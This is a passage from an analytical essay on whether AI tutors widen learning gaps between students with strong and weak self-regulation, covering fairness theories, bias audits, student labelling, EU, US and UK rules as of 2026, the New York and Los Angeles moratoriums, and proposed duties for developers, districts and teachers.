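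Parfit described an alternative, now called prioritarianism, in which a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. If a mark counts double for weak self-regulators, the tutor is worth 10 + 2 × 4 = 18, so it is better than no tutor. Harry Frankfurt argued in *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987) that what matters is whether everyone has enough. On that view the tutor helps a little, since weak self-regulators are now six marks short of the next course instead of ten, but most of them still can't follow that course. The tutor doesn't break a rule against doing harm, because it leaves nobody worse off.

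That last claim holds for learning but perhaps not for what students do with their marks. In *Equality, Priority, and Positional Goods* (2006), Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift discuss goods whose value depends on how much of them other people have. If a college has a fixed number of places, a student who gains four marks while her rivals gain ten becomes less likely to get in. The gap therefore matters more for an entrance exam than for learning to read.

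The theories conflict much less once the district considers supervised sessions. These have the same average as free use, but the gap is smaller and the weaker group scores higher, reaching 50. A district that looked only at averages would see no difference and buy the cheaper version. The example is optimistic, because supervision in Uttar Pradesh helped strong and weak students about equally. But even if both groups gained seven marks, giving priority to the worse off would favour supervision over free use, by 21 to 18.

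Replacing a lesson with the tutor changes the case, because weak self-regulators now lose three marks. Equality, sufficiency and the no-harm rule all count against the plan. Priority might not, because strong self-regulators gain 12 marks. If the weaker group's marks count double, the plan still comes out ahead by 12 to 6, and it fails only if they count more than four times as much. The plan also fails under a rule modelled on John Rawls's difference principle, which ranks plans first by how the worst-off group fares, regardless of how much the stronger group gains.

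The no-harm rule is hard to apply because a group can gain on average while some of its students do worse. Nobody can observe the same child both with and without the tutor, so a district can check only that no group it can identify does worse on average.

### Withholding a useful tutor

Refusing the tutor also harms students. In the invented district, each year without it leaves weak self-regulators four marks lower and strong ones ten marks lower than they would have been with it, and a child who can't follow the next year's course won't make up the lost learning. The argument for going ahead is strongest where teachers are scarce. A tutor can't displace an algebra teacher the school never had, and in Rajasthan many students were so far behind the textbook that they had little to lose from missing a lesson.

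But scarcity can also make a stopgap permanent. Trials in such places usually compare the software with schools as they are, so a government can't learn from them whether spending the same money on teachers would do more. A ministry that has a cheap tutor and slightly better test scores may also feel less pressure to hire teachers. The fair comparison is with the best alternative the school could afford, which may be another teacher or nothing, depending on the school.

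The argument also depends on who would benefit. In Sierra Leone, the weakest students may have gained almost nothing from the Gemini lessons. If so, they would have lost little by waiting for a version that suited them.

### What an algorithmic fairness check misses

Companies often test software for bias by checking whether its predictions are equally accurate for different groups. Ryan Baker and Aaron Hawn's review, *Algorithmic Bias in Education* (2021), similarly defines bias as a model performing substantially better for some groups than for others. They found that most research covered race, gender and nationality, and much less covered disability or parents' education.

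A tutor can pass a check for equal error rates and still teach some students much less than others. Suppose it advances 5% of students who haven't learned a skill and holds back 10% of those who have, and both rates are the same for strong and weak self-regulators. If strong self-regulators practise for 20 hours and weak ones for five, and both master two skills an hour, the strong ones master 40 skills and the weak ones ten. The check doesn't detect this gap because it compares errors per prediction, and the tutor makes no predictions about students while they are logged out.

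A tutor's predictions also matter for fairness, since knowledge tracing can move slow learners on too early. But in *Algorithmic Fairness in Education* (2020), René Kizilcec and Hansol Lee treat the model as only one of three places where unfairness can enter, along with how schools measure students and what people do with the model's output. They also consider the overall effect of the innovation, which may help every group and still widen the gap between them. In *Equity and Artificial Intelligence in Education* (2021), Kenneth Holstein and Shayan Doroudi go further and include the design of the whole system around the software and how teachers and students respond to it. A tutor designed for students who have a quiet room and a free hour puts those who don't at a disadvantage, regardless of its predictions.

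*Beyond "Fairness"* (2021), by Michael Madaio and colleagues, argues that even this kind of work can leave deeper injustices in place, because a tutor could treat every group equally well inside a school system that doesn't. They are right that no software audit will fix school funding. But a district that has to choose a maths program soon still needs a narrower test, and the most useful one is to measure how much each group learned after being offered the tutor.

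Bias checks also need a list of groups to compare, and students with weak self-regulation are rarely on it. American civil rights law protects students from discrimination by race, national origin, sex and disability, but no law specifically protects students who plan poorly. Students can miss practice for reasons other than carelessness. Young children plan less well than older ones, and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), which can count as a disability, makes it harder to start a task and stay with it. A teenager who looks after two siblings every evening may plan well and still miss her practice. A tutor that works only for students who open it unprompted could therefore put some protected groups at a disadvantage without using any information about them.

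### The cost of knowing who plans badly

A school has to identify weak self-regulators before it can give them more help, and its measures for doing so are poor. Suppose 250 of 1,000 students are weak self-regulators, and a screening tool correctly flags 70% of them and clears 80% of the other students. The tool would flag 175 weak self-regulators and miss 75. It would also flag 150 students who manage well, nearly half of the 325 students flagged.

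The harm a flag does depends on how the tutor or teacher responds to it. A student can ignore an unnecessary reminder, but she may learn less if the tutor gives her easier problems or if her teacher reads "low self-regulation" on a dashboard and stops expecting much. If she then does badly, her results will seem to confirm the flag. Labels can also last longer than the behaviour they describe, as the shifting study styles in EdNet suggest.

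Measuring study habits better would require more surveillance. A tutor could record when a child works at night, how long she pauses and how often she gives up, and a company could keep those records for years. Children who know that software monitors them for poor study habits may also learn to fake good ones, for example by leaving the program open during dinner.

Schools can avoid some of the problems with labelling students by acting on events instead of traits. "Has not practised for two weeks" is a fact that a teacher can check, and it stops being true when the student practises. It doesn't explain why the student hasn't practised, so somebody has to ask. Schools can also give everyone the same protected practice time, which requires no labels but spends money on students who would have practised anyway.

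### What the law requires in late 2026

European law focuses on software that helps decide a student's future. The EU's AI Act classes several uses in education as high-risk, including deciding admissions, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education a student should get, and detecting cheating in tests. Systems used in these ways must meet requirements on matters such as data quality and human oversight. The high-risk rules for education apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025; timeline last updated October 2026). The EU had planned to apply them in August 2026 but amended the Act that July, partly because the technical standards were late.

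Most tutors may be exempt from these rules. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) exclude programs that adjust the difficulty of exercises, tutoring systems that give feedback, and dashboards that track progress, because these generally don't make final decisions about a student's path. A tutor can lose this exemption if its output counts towards grades. The Commission's *Education and vocational training* gives the example of a learning assistant that produces a report on each student after every unit, which the teacher uses in grading.

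This boundary is open to argument. The Act's text, quoted in Limante (2026), includes evaluations whose results "steer the learning process", and a tutor that chooses the next problem from a student's answers surely steers it. The draft also classifies a system that determines a student's next course or module as high-risk, and the same program might choose both problems and modules. The Commission took comments on the draft until 23 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*.

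The draft also exempts software that students use by choice, unless it leads to a recognised qualification. That makes sense for a law concerned with decisions about students, but it leaves out voluntary use, where self-regulation matters most.

Some European rules apply sooner. The Act already bans software that infers students' emotions in schools, except for medical or safety reasons, so a tutor can't analyse a child's face for signs of boredom. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which made the July amendments, requires organisations that use AI to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, a weaker duty than the earlier one to ensure it. The Omnibus also lets more companies and schools process sensitive data, such as health records, to detect and correct bias, but only in exceptional cases and under strict safeguards. A company could conceivably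 use this exception to check whether its tutor fails students with ADHD, but these rules don't require it to find out whether weak self-regulators learn less.

In the United States, the federal government influences which programs schools choose mainly through funding. The Every Student Succeeds Act of 2015 sorts evidence into four tiers: randomised experiments, comparisons of similar groups, correlational studies with statistical controls, and a reasoned case for why a program should work. Schools that spend federal school-improvement funds on a program need evidence from one of the top three tiers. However, no tier requires evidence of how evenly a program improved outcomes, so a study of the keenest 5% of users could qualify for the third tier if it controlled for earlier scores.

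In January 2026 the UK government announced plans for AI tutoring tools in England's schools by the end of 2027, with up to 450,000 disadvantaged pupils a year expected to benefit. The Department for Education's *Generative AI: product safety standards* cover matters such as filtering, privacy and security, and an update that month added pupils' cognitive development. Standards like these can make tutors less likely to hand out answers, but they can't ensure that pupils use them, so the plan's effect on the gap will probably depend on when and where pupils use the tools.

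### The limits in New York and Los Angeles

The two largest American school districts have paused some or all student use of generative AI to examine it first. On 2 September 2026, New York City announced a one-year moratorium for students up to eighth grade, which will affect nearly 600,000 children, according to the New York City Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). Los Angeles went further the same day and barred all of its students, an estimated 378,000, from using generative AI on district devices for the school year. K-12 Dive reports that students there aged 13 or older could previously use approved tools after lessons in digital citizenship.

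Mills Rodrigo (2026) recalls in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* that both districts blocked ChatGPT soon after its release, then softened their stance within months. Parents' groups are better organised this time, and a reversal would meet more resistance.

New York's high schools can apply for five pilots, which are limited to 50,000 students in total. Students use the tools briefly, and a trained teacher supervises them. They may use Edia, a maths tutor, for 20 minutes a week in class and never for homework. These conditions count in the pilots' favour because they leave students few of the decisions that separate strong self-regulators from weak ones.

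The pilots are less likely to show who gains more. Students who use Edia for 20 minutes a week over 30 weeks get ten hours of tutoring. If they gained as much per hour as students in the Khanmigo trial, they would gain about 0.07 SD. A simple trial that didn't adjust for earlier scores would need roughly 100,000 students to detect a difference half that size between the gains of strong and weak self-regulators. That is twice the limit for all five pilots together.

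New York's process for approving software has a similar gap. The Mayor's Office promises a review that includes evidence of instructional impact. But Samuels writes in *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* that the existing review covers privacy and security, and that the district still has to build the capacity to judge bias, equity and effectiveness. A coalition of parents, students, teachers and experts is due to make recommendations in April 2027.

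A ban may also be hard to carry out. *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026) reports that generative AI is now part of presentation software, translation tools and Google Search. Los Angeles told students not to interact with the AI summaries above search results, but they can hardly avoid seeing them. In November, Google announced that schools could not use its search engine unless they opted in to AI, and the Los Angeles district said it was reviewing the announcement (Yu, 2026, *How will LAUSD respond to Google's AI mandate?*). Kelly Clancy, who leads a parents' group in New York, told Klein that giving up because AI is everywhere is "a lazy argument", and that restrictions can push companies to remove the worst features. Both points are fair, since a district can switch off a homework chatbot even if it can't remove every AI-written sentence.

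The effect on gaps between students is uncertain. Neither ban applies to phones at home, where students decide for themselves whether to think or copy. A student whose only computer belongs to the district loses access that a richer classmate keeps, which protects her if she would have copied answers but hurts her if she would have asked for explanations. Both bans target generative AI, so schools can keep the older practice programs, which 5 percent of students use heavily. New York exempts tools that students with disabilities and English learners need, which is important for fairness because some of them can't take part in lessons without the software.

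### Duties for developers, districts and teachers

Because the law sets few requirements about who learns from an automated tutor, most of the responsibility falls on the people who make it, buy it and use it in class.

Developers should publish usage figures that cover every student with an account, including those who never logged in, and report results for everyone assigned to the tutor. Khan Academy's researchers showed that this is possible when they counted the students who never used MAP Accelerator. Developers should report the figures separately for students who started with low scores and, where schools have measured it, for those with weak self-regulation. Schools often cause much of the low use, as companies may object, but buyers still need to know what happens in ordinary schools. Students in small groups need protection, because a table row that covers only three students can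 identify them.

Districts have the most power, because they write the contracts. Suppose a district buys 10,000 licences at $20 each. If 5% of students reach the recommended dose, the district has spent $400 for each of them. Paying partly by use would give the company a reason to get the other 95% to use the tutor more, though it might do so by adding badges and easy questions. Paying for growth is closer to what the district wants, but it rewards companies for helping whoever is easiest to help. A company that earns $10 for each student who meets a growth target will send a $1 reminder but won't make a $15 phone call. If the district pays $30 for students who started in the lowest third, the call is worth making as long as it works more than half the time.

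Even that contract would pay for some improvement that would have happened anyway, so the district should pay only for growth beyond that of similar students who are still waiting for the tutor. The contract would also base payments on starting scores, so the company would earn $30 for sending a reminder to a well-organised student with weak maths.

Districts should also keep paying staff to supervise tutoring sessions. A supervisor who earns $25 an hour and runs two half-hour sessions a week for groups of ten costs $75 per student over 30 weeks. Offering this to the lowest third of 10,000 students would cost about $250,000, more than all the licences. This cost is the most serious objection to these proposals, since many districts buy software because they can't afford staff. A cheaper option is to buy fewer licences and have teachers run the sessions in lesson time, as the Arlington teachers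 did in the younger grades. If a district can neither pay supervisors nor set aside lesson time, it should expect the tutor to help mainly the students who need it least.

Before the rollout starts, the district should state in its evaluation plan what result would stop the rollout. Otherwise the rule will be open to negotiation when results arrive, and by then the district will have trained the teachers, signed the renewal and found good reasons to wait another year. For example, it might decide to stop if the estimated effect on weak self-regulators is below −0.05 SD, and test 1,600 of them, half with the tutor, so that the standard error is about 0.05. This rule would stop a tutor that truly lowers their scores by 0.10 SD about 84% of the time, and a tutor with no effect about 16% of the time. Requiring a more negative estimate before stopping would produce fewer false alarms but miss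 more harm. A district that thinks harm to weaker students is worse than delay should accept some false alarms.

Teachers can ask a student why she stopped practicing, which neither the contract nor the software can do. They should look at who has stopped practicing as well as who is scoring badly, give those students time and help in school, and keep setting them work at the level they are meant to reach. But a teacher with 150 students can't follow up on 40 alerts a week, so a district that wants teachers to do this has to take something else off their timetable.

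Companies can also fairly point out that their products change faster than schools can test them. A year-long trial may end after the company has replaced the model being tested, and the new version may be better at starting conversations or worse at withholding answers. Districts can't repeat a full trial for every update, but they can check within a few weeks whether the students who had stopped practising have resumed, and delay the update for everyone else if they haven't.
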